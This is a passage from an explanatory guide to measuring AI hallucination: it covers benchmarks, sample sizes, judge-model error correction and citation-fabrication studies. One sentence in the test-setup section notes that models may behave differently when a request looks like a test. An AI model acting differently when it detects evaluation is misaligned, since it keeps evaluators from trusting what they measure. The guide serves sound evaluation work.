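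SimpleQA Verified, also from Google, is a set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions with duplicates removed and faulty answers corrected. Like AA-Omniscience, it tests memory, but its main score is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. An F-score is a poor guide to how much a model guesses. In the earlier SimpleQA experiment, GPT-5-mini gave far more wrong answers when told to guess, but its F-score works out at 22%, compared with 23% on the plain questions.

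| Test | What the model receives | What counts against it | Closest office task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | A hard question | Wrong answers. Abstaining is neutral in the net score | Expert questions without search |
| SimpleQA Verified | A short factual question | Wrong answers and, more mildly, abstaining | Quick factual questions without search |
| Vectara's leaderboard | A document to summarize | Statements that the document does not support | Summaries |
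| FACTS Grounding | A long document and a request | Unsupported statements, or failing to address the request | Questions about a report or contract |

A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. Voss quotes Vectara's July 2026 rates as 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5% for "Mistral" and 7% for GPT 5.4. However, Jackson and colleagues put a September 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models whose high hallucination rates made their facts unreliable. Both results could be right, because keeping to a text and admitting ignorance are different skills. But given the confusion over Carbon, a buyer should check Voss's figures on Vectara's own leaderboard. A buyer would also need to know which of Mistral's many models the 5% describes before using that figure.

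### New questions, similar ranks

Even a benchmark that matches the task has a fixed set of questions, and a model may do well because those questions happen to suit it or were in its training data. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested this by generating new questions. Their system picks a topic, retrieves a Wikipedia passage and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. A panel of small models answers the candidate questions to help the system avoid ones that are too easy. A final step favours questions that some models get right and others get wrong. Deniz and colleagues then compared the models' ranks on the new questions with their ranks on an existing hallucination leaderboard, counting an abstention as a success on the new test.

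The two rankings were similar. Seven of the 14 models in the main comparison kept the same rank, namely the top four (GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o) and the bottom three. The largest moves were in the middle, where Gemma 4 31B fell from fifth to tenth and Grok 4 rose from tenth to joint sixth. Only nine of the 91 possible pairs of models swapped order.

Some of that movement would occur between any two samples of questions. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree: it is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau between the rankings on the old and new questions is about 0.78 across the 14 models. When Deniz and colleagues generated the new test three times, the rankings from those runs had an average tau of about 0.74 with one another. The old and new rankings therefore agreed about as well as the rankings from repeated runs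 of the new test, so there is little sign that familiar questions had distorted the old ranking.

Error rates changed far more than ranks. GPT-5's fell from 16% on the old questions to 7% on the new ones, and Grok 4's fell from 34% to 9%. On the new questions, all but the weakest model scored within about seven points of one another, so Gemma's drop of five places reflected a difference of less than two percentage points. A buyer can expect a model near the top of such a list to stay near the top on similar questions, but not to keep its published error rate. The difference between fifth place and tenth isn't worth paying extra for.

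Error rates also varied widely with the type of answer. The average was 31.7% for questions with numerical or statistical answers, but less than 9% for those about years, decades or historical periods. Two tests with different shares of statistical questions could therefore give the same model very different error rates. But all the questions were short and factual, so the study can't show whether the ranking would hold for other tasks.

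Artificial Analysis had a similar problem with its own benchmark. Version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, removes questions that had become too easy or had already been published, fixes ambiguous or faulty ones, and adds new ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. Net scores fell by two points on average, but the median fall was only 0.6, so most models' scores barely changed and a few fell sharply.

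Those drops don't mean the models got worse. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30, for a net score of 30. If the tester removes 20 easy questions that the model got right, its net score falls to 12.5 and its accuracy falls from 50% to 37.5%. Its hallucination rate stays at 40%, because the denominator excludes correct answers. In practice, the new and revised questions can change that rate too. A chart of a model's progress should use scores from only one version, so the 2025 figures above don't belong on the same chart as the 2026 ones.

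### From a leaderboard to a shortlist

Even so, a leaderboard is a sensible place to start, mainly because it is free. Artificial Analysis had scored 86 models when it launched version 1.1, far more than an institute could test. It doesn't develop the models it ranks. Its samples are also large. With 3,000 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about two points, compared with seven for a sample of 200.

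Most of the questions are private, too, so developers can't easily train on them. Artificial Analysis publishes a small subset, chosen so that models would score about the same on public and private questions. At launch, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. If a model later scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained on the public ones.

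The institute can match these tests to the columns of its category sheet. Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding bear on wrong figures and misattributed claims, since both check statements against a source. AA-Omniscience bears on false claims without a source, which are most likely when the library has nothing on the subject and the model answers from memory. None of these tests separately counts invented references or false reports of absence. The institute could therefore drop the models that do badly on document tests and keep four or five. If one of those has a high AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, as Claude Opus 5.5 does, the institute can still consider it for a job where the model can search, but has reason to include some memo topics on which the library holds no papers.

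A specialized benchmark may match a particular use more closely than any of these. One that is relevant to a law firm is Artificial Analysis's version of a test by the legal AI company Harvey, which has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice. It checks each finished document against the source files and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. That rule suits a partner deciding whether a draft can go out. It is less useful for learning which errors to look for, because a draft with an invented clause and a draft that omits a required argument both fail.

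The published score also has to apply to the service the buyer will use. Most of the leading results above come from models at their highest effort setting, where they reason longest before answering. On Artificial Analysis's general index of ability, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, and maximum effort costs ten times as much per task. An office that plans to pay for low effort should look for the low-effort score.

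With open models, which anyone can download and host, the choice of host also matters. Some hosts save money by storing the model's numbers at lower precision or capping the length of its answers, and some introduce bugs. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) compared 103 hosted services, covering six open models, with copies that Artificial Analysis ran itself, and 24 of the services scored lower by more than chance would explain. The comparison covered scientific reasoning, tool use and recall from long documents, but did not measure hallucination directly. Still, a hosted model that loses details from a long document will probably also make more faithfulness errors, so the institute should run its own tests through the host it plans to use.

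## Building a test set and grading the answers

The institute now has a category sheet and a shortlist of four or five models, but no error rates for its own memos. To measure those rates, it has to choose requests, give them to each model under fixed conditions, break the answers into claims, grade the claims, check some of the grades by hand, and correct the rates for grading mistakes.

Official guidance covers much of this work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) collects good practice from ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and does not cover how to build new ones. The draft guide in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is also for organizations that deploy models. In August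 2026, NIST invited comments on another draft (*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, 2026). According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), that draft sets out a four-stage method for organizations that want to build their own evaluations.

### Ordinary requests and costly ones

The best source of test items is the requests that staff have already made. If the institute has a log of 3,000 requests from the past six months, it can sort them by task, such as evidence memos, single figures and comparisons of papers, and draw at random from each group. People who are asked to make up test questions tend to choose hard or unusual ones, which makes the measured error rates higher than those users will see. The log will be missing some requests, because staff stop asking for things that the old system did badly. The institute can partly correct for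 this by asking people who rarely use the assistant for the last ten questions they took to a librarian.

Before seeing any model's answers, someone who knows the subject should write a short note for each item on what a correct answer contains and where the evidence is. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) did this in *Refusing the Impossible*, which tests whether models decline impossible programming requests. Each of their 270 requests came with one sentence explaining why it was impossible. They also wrote 91 similar but possible requests, so that a model couldn't do well by refusing everything.

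A random sample will contain few high-stakes requests. A question about an infant's dose or a retracted trial may come up once in a hundred requests. The institute should write extra high-stakes items and keep their results separate. Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of 300 ordinary requests and 20% of 100 high-stakes ones. Pooling them gives 8.75%, which describes neither group. If high-stakes requests make up 1% of the real workload, the overall rate is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 5.2%.

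### The same conditions for every model

Before the test, the institute should write down the whole configuration, including the host and the contents of the paper library on that day. It also needs to record the configuration of any model that grades the answers.

An institute will probably want to adjust its instructions before the final test, and it must do that on different requests from those it reports results for. The International Network calls failing to separate these two sets "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the items for adjustments and the rest for the final test, but it adds that the absolute number of items is usually what matters. An institute that only wants to compare three versions of its instructions could do so on 50 requests and keep the rest for the final test.

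If the institute plans to use one set of instructions unchanged, it should test every model with that set. If it plans to tailor the instructions to the model it chooses, it should tailor them to each candidate before testing, with equal effort for each.

Having someone read the full answers from a trial run of about 20 requests catches problems that an average score would hide. Dasu and colleagues found that some models used up their whole length limit on reasoning and returned an empty answer. The judge model often graded the empty answer as a refusal, which counts as a success on an impossible request. They therefore counted empty answers as failures without sending them to the judge model. Models may also behave differently when a request looks like a test, which is a reason to keep the original wording, including typing errors.

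A model can answer the same request differently even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how providers group requests for processing. Running each item several times shows whether an error is constant or occasional. To estimate what a user will see on a single attempt, the institute should average the runs rather than pick the best one.

### How many requests

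If a model's true error rate were 3%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of answering 100 requests without an error. So this result rules out rates much above 3%, but not a rate of 2%. In general, after *n* independent items with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. To show that an error occurs in fewer than one memo in a thousand, the institute would need about 3,000 memos with no errors.

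Comparing two models usually takes more items. If their true error rates are *p* and *q*, the number of independent items needed for each model is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The constant 7.85 comes from choosing a 5% significance level and 80% power, both common choices. With these settings, a test finds a difference between two equally good models one time in 20, and detects a real difference of the stated size four times in five.

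| True error rates | Items needed per model |
|---|---|
| 4% and 16% | about 95 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 |
| 4% and 8% | about 550 |
| 4% and 6% | about 1,860 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

With 200 items per model, as in the invented table at the start, a test would detect a real difference between error rates of 4% and 8% only about 40% of the time. Finding no difference in a test of that size is therefore weak evidence that the models are equal.

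The formula assumes the models' errors are unrelated. If both models answer the same requests, they will often fail on the same ones, and those shared failures don't affect the comparison. Suppose half of the better model's errors are on requests the other model also gets wrong. Then about 385 requests are enough to tell a 4% error rate from an 8% one, provided the analysis compares the models request by request.

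Tests with expert graders are often much smaller. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, had 17 practitioners review the answers of 11 models to questions about life cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental impact. The design was careful in other ways. Reviewers did not know which model had written an answer, and the team held a trial round and discarded its results. But the 168 reviews work out at about 15 per model. If reviewers found errors in six of 15 answers, the 95% interval would run from about 20% to 64%. The study can support its overall finding, that 37% of responses contained inaccurate or misleading information, far better than a ranking of the models. (Its rates of invented citations need extra care, because the formula that the paper gives for them counts correct citations.)

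An interval's width also depends on which accuracy it estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular items in a test from its accuracy on all similar items. The interval for all similar items is the one that matters when choosing a model, and it is wider because it allows for chance in which items were in the test. As NIST points out, two models can differ clearly on a fixed set of questions without differing clearly on similar ones.

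### Errors that come in groups

Errors within a memo tend to occur together, so 30 memos with 20 checkable claims each would provide far fewer than 600 independent items. If the model misreads a paper's main table, for example, it may get every figure from that table wrong.

The design effect measures how much this costs. If the tester grades *m* claims from each answer, and *r* is the correlation between claims in the same answer, the design effect is

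1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent claims. A correlation of 0 means that errors within an answer are independent, and a correlation of 1 means that an answer's claims are either all right or all wrong. With five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so 550 claims are equivalent to only 250 independent ones. To tell 4% from 8%, the institute would need about 1,210 claims from 242 memos per model.

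Grading more claims from each memo soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.3, five claims from a memo are worth 2.3 independent ones, ten are worth 2.7, and no number is worth more than 3.3. The same formula applies to repeated runs. If runs of the same request have a correlation of 0.8, five runs are worth only about 1.2 separate requests. Adding new requests therefore improves the precision of a measured rate much more than adding runs does.

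Testers also have to decide which claims belong in the same group. In the HalluHard benchmark, Fan and colleagues graded up to five claims from each of three replies in 100 conversations per subject, for at most 1,500 claims. The replies in a conversation aren't independent, since between 3% and 20% of a model's wrong references in its first reply turned up again later. Each group should therefore be a whole conversation, with up to 15 claims. If the correlation within a conversation were 0.3, the 1,500 claims would provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

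The tester can find the interval without knowing the correlation by using the bootstrap. A computer draws whole memos at random from the results, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample, and calculates the error rate. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. Drawing whole memos instead of single claims accounts for the grouping.

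### Twenty cells at once

A profile with four tasks and five types of error has 20 cells. If two models were equally good in every cell, and the cells were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Someone who searches the finished table for the largest gap will therefore often find one that is due to chance.

The usual remedy divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which leaves 0.25% for each cell. Telling 4% from 8% then takes about 1,050 items per model instead of 550. This is much more work, and it treats every cell as equally important. The institute could use fewer items by deciding in advance which two or three cells will settle the choice. It might pick wrong figures and misattributed claims in evidence memos. It can treat the other cells as leads, and test any surprising gap again on new requests before acting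 on it.

Graders can count all five types of error in the same memo, so the 20 cells don't require 20 separate samples. At 550 memos per task, the institute would need 2,200 memos from each model instead of 11,000. That is far more than a small staff can read, which is the main reason to use a judge model.

### From an answer to a list of claims

Graders disagree less about a single statement than about a whole page, so most current methods split an answer into atomic claims. Suppose a memo includes the sentence "A 2024 trial of 1,200 Kenyan children found that the vaccine cut infections by 40%". A grader could check the year, the number of children, the country and the size of the effect separately. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so in "it cut infections by 40%", the name of the vaccine should replace "it".

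The way a tester splits answers into claims affects the error rate. If a sentence gets only the year wrong, its error rate is 25% when split into four claims and 50% when split into two. Padding memos with obvious statements also lowers a model's error rate per claim. The institute should split every model's answers by the same method, and report the share of memos with at least one error alongside the share of wrong claims. If 4% of claims were wrong and the errors were independent, 56% of memos with 20 claims would contain at least one error. The real share would be lower because errors come in groups.

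FActScore (2023) split model-written biographies into short facts and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a model writes a search query for each claim, reads the results, and can repeat this for up to five searches before deciding whether the results support the claim. But SAFE uses only short search extracts, so it can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table on page 8 of a document, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous.

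Fan and colleagues built a judge that opens the full web page or PDF and stops searching once it has enough evidence. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours labelling about 120 claims from ten answers to test it. SAFE, OpenAI's web search and the new judge all matched the human labels on 94–98% of claims when judging whether a cited source existed and had the right details. When judging whether the source supported the claim, SAFE matched the labels on 82% of claims, OpenAI's search on 85% and the new judge on 88%, while the two postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5%. Reading the full text probably helps, but claims from ten answers are too few to establish a gap of three to six points.

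Their method would need two changes before the institute could use it. It extracts only claims that come with a reference, so it would miss the category sheet's "false claim without a source". It also grades the same number of claims from short and long answers, so it measures the average error rate per answer rather than the error rate across all claims. Fan and colleagues don't split answers that contain computer code into separate claims, because a function that appears in no published package may be defined a few lines earlier. The software team should do the same and grade each reply as a whole.

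For memos, the institute can let the judge read the cited papers from its own library instead of searching the web. NIST (2026) is developing tools that isolate each claim and have a judge model check it against the cited material.

### How well models spot errors

A judge model can make the same kinds of error as the models it grades. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 14 models detect hallucinations in text they are given. Its benchmark, HaluCheck, includes Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions in which other models changed names, numbers or details, so the researchers knew exactly which words were wrong. It also includes descriptions of people, places and events that don't exist, and records of AI agents carrying out tasks in several steps.

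The models could answer that a text contained a hallucination, that it did not, or that they were uncertain. "Uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always chose it would score 50%, the same as a coin toss. The table shows results for English text. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Score on altered passages | "Uncertain" | Right, when it gave a verdict | Invented subjects flagged outright |
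|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 17% | 92% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 1% | 82% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 16% | 75% | 8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 56% | 84% | 93% |

GPT-5 Mini scored lower than GPT-5.4 mainly because it answered "uncertain" for more than half the passages. When it gave a definite answer, it was right more often than GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, flagged only 7% of the invented subjects and answered "uncertain" for the other 93%. A tester would therefore miss nearly all of them by counting "uncertain" as a pass, but none by sending those cases to a person. The two smaller models' high scores on invented subjects aren't necessarily a strength, because that part of the test had no genuine subjects and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

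Finding the exact error was harder than noticing that something was wrong. On a measure that combines the share of wrong phrases found with the share of flagged phrases that were wrong, GPT-5.4 scored 43% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%. A profile has to record which claim is wrong and in what way, so these scores matter more here than the overall verdicts. Dasu and colleagues saw a similar drop with their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which agreed with human labels on 94% of outcomes but on only 67% of labels for how the model behaved when it hallucinated.

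Records of agents' work were harder still to check. The best score was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, where most models did no better than chance. On average, the models caught 84% of the records in which an agent misread a result, 82% of those with a faulty tool call and 73% of those with a plan based on an unsupported assumption. Their overall scores were lower, so they must also have flagged many records that had no errors.

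The institute's judge should do better on text than these results suggest, because it will have the papers, while the HaluCheck models worked from memory. In a separate trial with five smaller models, web search improved detection, generally by more than extra reasoning did. The errors in HaluCheck are artificial, but this seems to matter little for text, since the models that scored well on them also scored well on real hallucinations, with a correlation of 0.87 in Chinese and 0.95 in English. For agents the correlation was only 0.17, so anyone choosing a judge for agents should test it on real mistakes.

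### Correcting the rate

Because judges make mistakes, people have to grade a sample of the same answers. Two numbers summarize the comparison. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of error-free answers that it passes. Dasu and colleagues labelled 138 answers by hand:

| | Judge: hallucination | Judge: no hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| People: hallucination | 42 | 3 |
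| People: no hallucination | 5 | 88 |

Sensitivity is 42/45, or 93.3%, and specificity is 88/93, or 94.6%. Both figures may be slightly too high because of how the team checked its labels. It first labelled the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, then re-examined only the cases where the two disagreed, so any mistake that both made would have gone uncorrected.

The judge's flags are a mixture of real errors that it caught and false alarms:

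observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula from 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for judge models. On the impossible requests, the observed hallucination rate was 54%. The formula barely changes this, giving (0.540 + 0.946 − 1) / (0.933 + 0.946 − 1), or about 55%. An observed rate of 8% would fall to 3%, because most of the flags would be false alarms.

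| Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 54% | 55% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 8% | 3% |
| 5% | below zero |

This judge's false alarms and missed errors cancel out at an observed error rate of about 45%. The observed rate is too high below that point and too low above it. At an observed rate of 5%, the judge flags no more answers than it would if every answer were correct, so the data can't distinguish the true rate from zero. Good models tend to have low error rates, which false alarms distort the most.

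The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks, because sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the observed rate and these estimates. With the judge above and an observed rate of 8% on 270 answers, this interval runs from 0% to 9%. The usual interval, which treats the judge as perfect, runs from 5% to 12% and excludes the corrected rate of 3%. About two-thirds of the uncertainty in the first interval comes from estimating specificity on 93 answers. When errors are rare, the institute should therefore spend most of its hand-checking on answers that are likely to be correct. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

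Their interval treats answers as independent. When claims come in groups, the bootstrap can account for both the grouping and the judge's mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it after GPT-5.4 labelled 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of 82 papers as similar or not. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program drew 82 papers with replacement, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity based on 164 pairs with known labels, and applied the formula.

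### When the correction makes things worse

The formula assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every answer it grades. If it is more accurate on one model's answers than another's, a shared correction can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) showed this using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a shared correction, Gemma was 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. A second judge gave the same wrong order.

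The cause is the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large was the judge, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the models. Correcting each model separately removed the false confidence, but the new interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful.

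Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the share of correct answers in a hand-labelled sample of each model's answers, then adjusts that share according to how the judge's verdicts on the whole test differ from its verdicts on the sample. It gives a poor judge little weight. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of five. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model before relying on any correction, and making weaker claims when that accuracy is low or differs between the models. This check can still miss a problem on some questions. In mathematics, the two models had almost exactly the same share of correct answers and the judge showed no clear difference in accuracy between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma nine points behind.

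A judge's accuracy can also vary with the type of item. In the study by Dasu and colleagues, most disagreements between the judge and people involved requests that a programmer could fulfil, typically when a model used a real package but invented a function in it. The judge was therefore probably more accurate on the impossible requests than the table above implies, and lowering their error rate from 8% to 3% may be too large a correction. In the institute's profile, a judge might catch nearly every invented reference but miss many misattributed claims. Each column therefore needs its own estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and a column with only a few real errors in the hand-checked sample won't give a usable estimate of sensitivity.

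When errors are rare, the institute can avoid the formula by having people check every flag. Suppose the judge flags 22 of a model's 270 memos, and people confirm errors in eight of them. They also read 100 of the 248 memos the judge passed and find no errors. By the 3/*n* rule, at most about 3% of the passed memos contain an error, or about seven more memos. The total is therefore between eight and 15 of the 270 memos, or roughly 3% to 6%. This takes 122 checks, fewer than the 138 labels in the study by Dasu and colleagues. If people do the same for each model on the shortlist, the institute doesn't have to assume that the judge is equally accurate on all of them.

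## Measuring fabricated and distorted citations

The institute's category sheet has separate rows for references that do not exist, references with wrong details, and real papers that do not say what the memo attributes to them. The first two are reference failures, and the third is a content failure. Published "citation hallucination rates" often combine these errors or leave one out, so a model with a low rate may still misreport half of the papers it cites.

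### Checking a citation

A grader checks whether a source exists by looking up its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles, and searching for its title. A program can search Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which are large catalogues of research. If none of them lists the source, someone should search the web before calling it invented, because the catalogues miss some government reports, books and papers in other languages. A working DOI doesn't prove that the cited source exists, since it may lead to a different paper.

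If the source exists, the grader compares the reference's authors, title, year, journal and DOI with those in the catalogue record. A program can do most of this too, as long as it allows for papers that exist both as an online draft and as a journal article.

Checking support takes much longer, because someone has to open the source and find the relevant passage. The postgraduates who labelled claims for HalluHard needed about five minutes for each. Many claims are partly right, so the tester should decide beforehand how to count those. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model writes that SimpleQA gathers challenging questions on diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. The reference is correct, but SimpleQA is designed for questions whose answers do not change over time. Fan and colleagues count the whole claim as an error.

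### Ten models and 69,557 citations

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) is one of the largest tests of reference failures. It covers ten small and mid-sized models and about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedical research, and artificial intelligence. The models had no search tool and were instructed to list at least eight papers and to cite only those they were confident existed. These instructions conflict when a model can reliably cite only five papers on a topic.

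A program extracted 69,557 citations from the answers and looked for each one in the three catalogues. It scored the best match from 0 to 100, with up to 60 points for how similar the title was, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Citations that scored at least 80 were "confirmed", and Naser counts all the others as hallucinated in the main results. A looser rule accepts scores of 65 or more.

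| Model | Citations | Hallucinated, main rule | Hallucinated, looser rule | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% | 2 → 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% | 3 → 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% | 4 → 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% | 5 → 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% | 6 → 10 |
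| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% | 7 → 7 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% | 8 → 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% | 9 → 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% | 10 → 9 |

The rate varied by subject as well as by model. Under the main rule, it was 26.6% in artificial intelligence, 39.4% in biomedical research, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser suggests that models learn more of the literature in artificial intelligence because much of it is free online, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

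### Most "hallucinated" papers were probably real

The main rule rejects many citations of real papers. Suppose a title has 12 different words and the model leaves off a five-word subtitle. Seven of the 12 words match, which earns 35 points, and the correct authors and year add 40. With a total of 75, the citation is classified as a hallucination, although any reader could find the paper from it. But a citation with the exact title, the right year and an entirely invented author list scores 80 and counts as confirmed.

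Of the citations that failed Naser's main rule, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79 and were labelled "probable real". To test the labels, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 citations from each of three groups. It found all 75 confirmed papers, 71 of the probable ones, and eight of those that scored below 65. If those samples are representative, about 17% of the 69,557 citations refer to papers that do not exist, compared with 42% under the main rule.

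The choice of rule also changes the comparison between models. The worst model's rate is five times the best one's under the main rule but only two and a half times under the looser one. Under the looser rule, GPT-5-nano drops out of the top three and Llama 4 Scout moves out of the bottom two. These published ranks contradict Naser's statement that the top three and bottom two places are the same under both rules. A buyer who wants to avoid invented papers would therefore do better with Llama 4 Maverick than with GPT-5-nano, although GPT-5-nano ranks higher under the main rule.

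The two GPT-5 models also made an unusual mix of errors. Naser calls a citation a "distant chimera" if it scores between 30 and 49, which means it only loosely resembles any real paper. Chimeras made up 37% of GPT-5-mini's hallucinated citations and 29% of GPT-5-nano's, compared with 1–3% for nearly every other model. They were also more common as a share of all citations, at about 4% for GPT-5-mini and 7% for GPT-5-nano, compared with less than 2% for a model in the usual range, so the difference isn't just due to the GPT-5 models making fewer of the milder errors. This matters to an editor, because a slightly wrong title often still leads to the real paper, while a chimera may not correspond to any paper at all.

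### What the models were asked to do

Naser asked models both for the most important and influential papers on a topic and for key papers behind recent advances, from 2020 to 2025. The hallucination rate was 55.0% for the influential ("seminal") papers and 74.1% for the recent ones. Every model did worse on recent papers, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Recent papers have had less time to appear in training text, and some came out after training ended. An institute that mostly asks for the latest evidence should therefore test models with that kind of request.

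However, the overall rate is 42%, lower than both 55.0% and 74.1%, probably because the total includes a much easier task. In some requests, Naser gave the models a list of candidate papers and told them to choose the five most relevant. Judging from the totals, each model received about 606 such requests, and five choices from each would supply about 30,000 of the 69,557 citations. Few of those would be invented, so they would lower the overall rate.

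If so, the ranking needs even more care. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano produced less than half as many citations as most other models. If they answered the list requests in full, about 85% of GPT-5-mini's citations and 92% of GPT-5-nano's came from the list, and their low rates would be a poor guide to how they cite from memory. The dataset is public, so anyone relying on the ranking can recalculate it without the list task.

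Naser also concludes that models invent citations only because users ask for them, based on a control condition in which none of 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. But the models in that condition were instructed not to cite papers, so the result shows that they followed this instruction. A better control would be to ask about the topic without mentioning citations.

### Right title, wrong authors

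A score that counts references with invented authors as correct misses a common error. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, checked each part of a reference separately. They had nine open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters write 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer science topics. They checked the references against OpenAlex, then had GPT-5.4-mini search the web for any that did not fully match. Two experts agreed with 93% of a sample of 200 labels.

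Every model got the authors right less often than any other field. The table shows how often each field was correct when the models had to supply 15 references at a time.

| Field | Lowest of the nine models | Qwen2.5-32B | Highest of the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3.4% | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Journal or conference | 12.5% | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| Title | 10.9% | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| Year | 21.5% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
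| DOI | 6.4% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Everything | 0.4% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Qwen2.5-32B gave a real title 40.2% of the time and the right authors 13.1% of the time, so at most about a third of its real titles came with the right authors. One wrong name can make an author list incorrect, whereas a year is a single number that a model can sometimes guess. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B did worse on titles than on journals when asked for 10 or 15 references, although Chen and colleagues write that journals were harder for every model and every number of references.

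The DOI result is odd, because a DOI is an arbitrary string and should be harder to remember than a title. Chen and colleagues think that Qwen2.5-32B memorized an unusual number of them. Another possible explanation is that the checking method looks up a reference by its DOI first, so it might count a DOI that belongs to another paper as correct. Anyone who reuses the method should check that the DOI leads to the paper with the stated title.

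The models gave less accurate references when asked for more of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, for example, got 57% of titles right when it supplied five references and 33% when it supplied 15. The first two references in a list were the most accurate. Citation style made no measurable difference, so a tester can use one style and test more topics. These models are much smaller than those on the institute's shortlist, so the percentages won't apply to the shortlisted models, but the results are a good reason to check author lists separately.

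Author lists can also help spot bad references. Naser trained a program to separate hallucinated citations from confirmed ones using only their text. The phrase "et al." appeared in 22% of the confirmed citations and 5% of the hallucinated ones. Given one citation of each kind, the program ranked the hallucinated one as more suspicious 88% of the time. When its training data included no examples from the model it was checking, that figure ranged from 92% for GPT-4o-mini to 67% for Kimi K2.5. Some models' bad citations are therefore harder to recognize from other models' mistakes. But the program was trained on Naser's main labels, so much of what it flags will be real papers with imperfect details. It could help decide which references to check first, but a catalogue search is still a better test.

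### Famous papers and obscure ones

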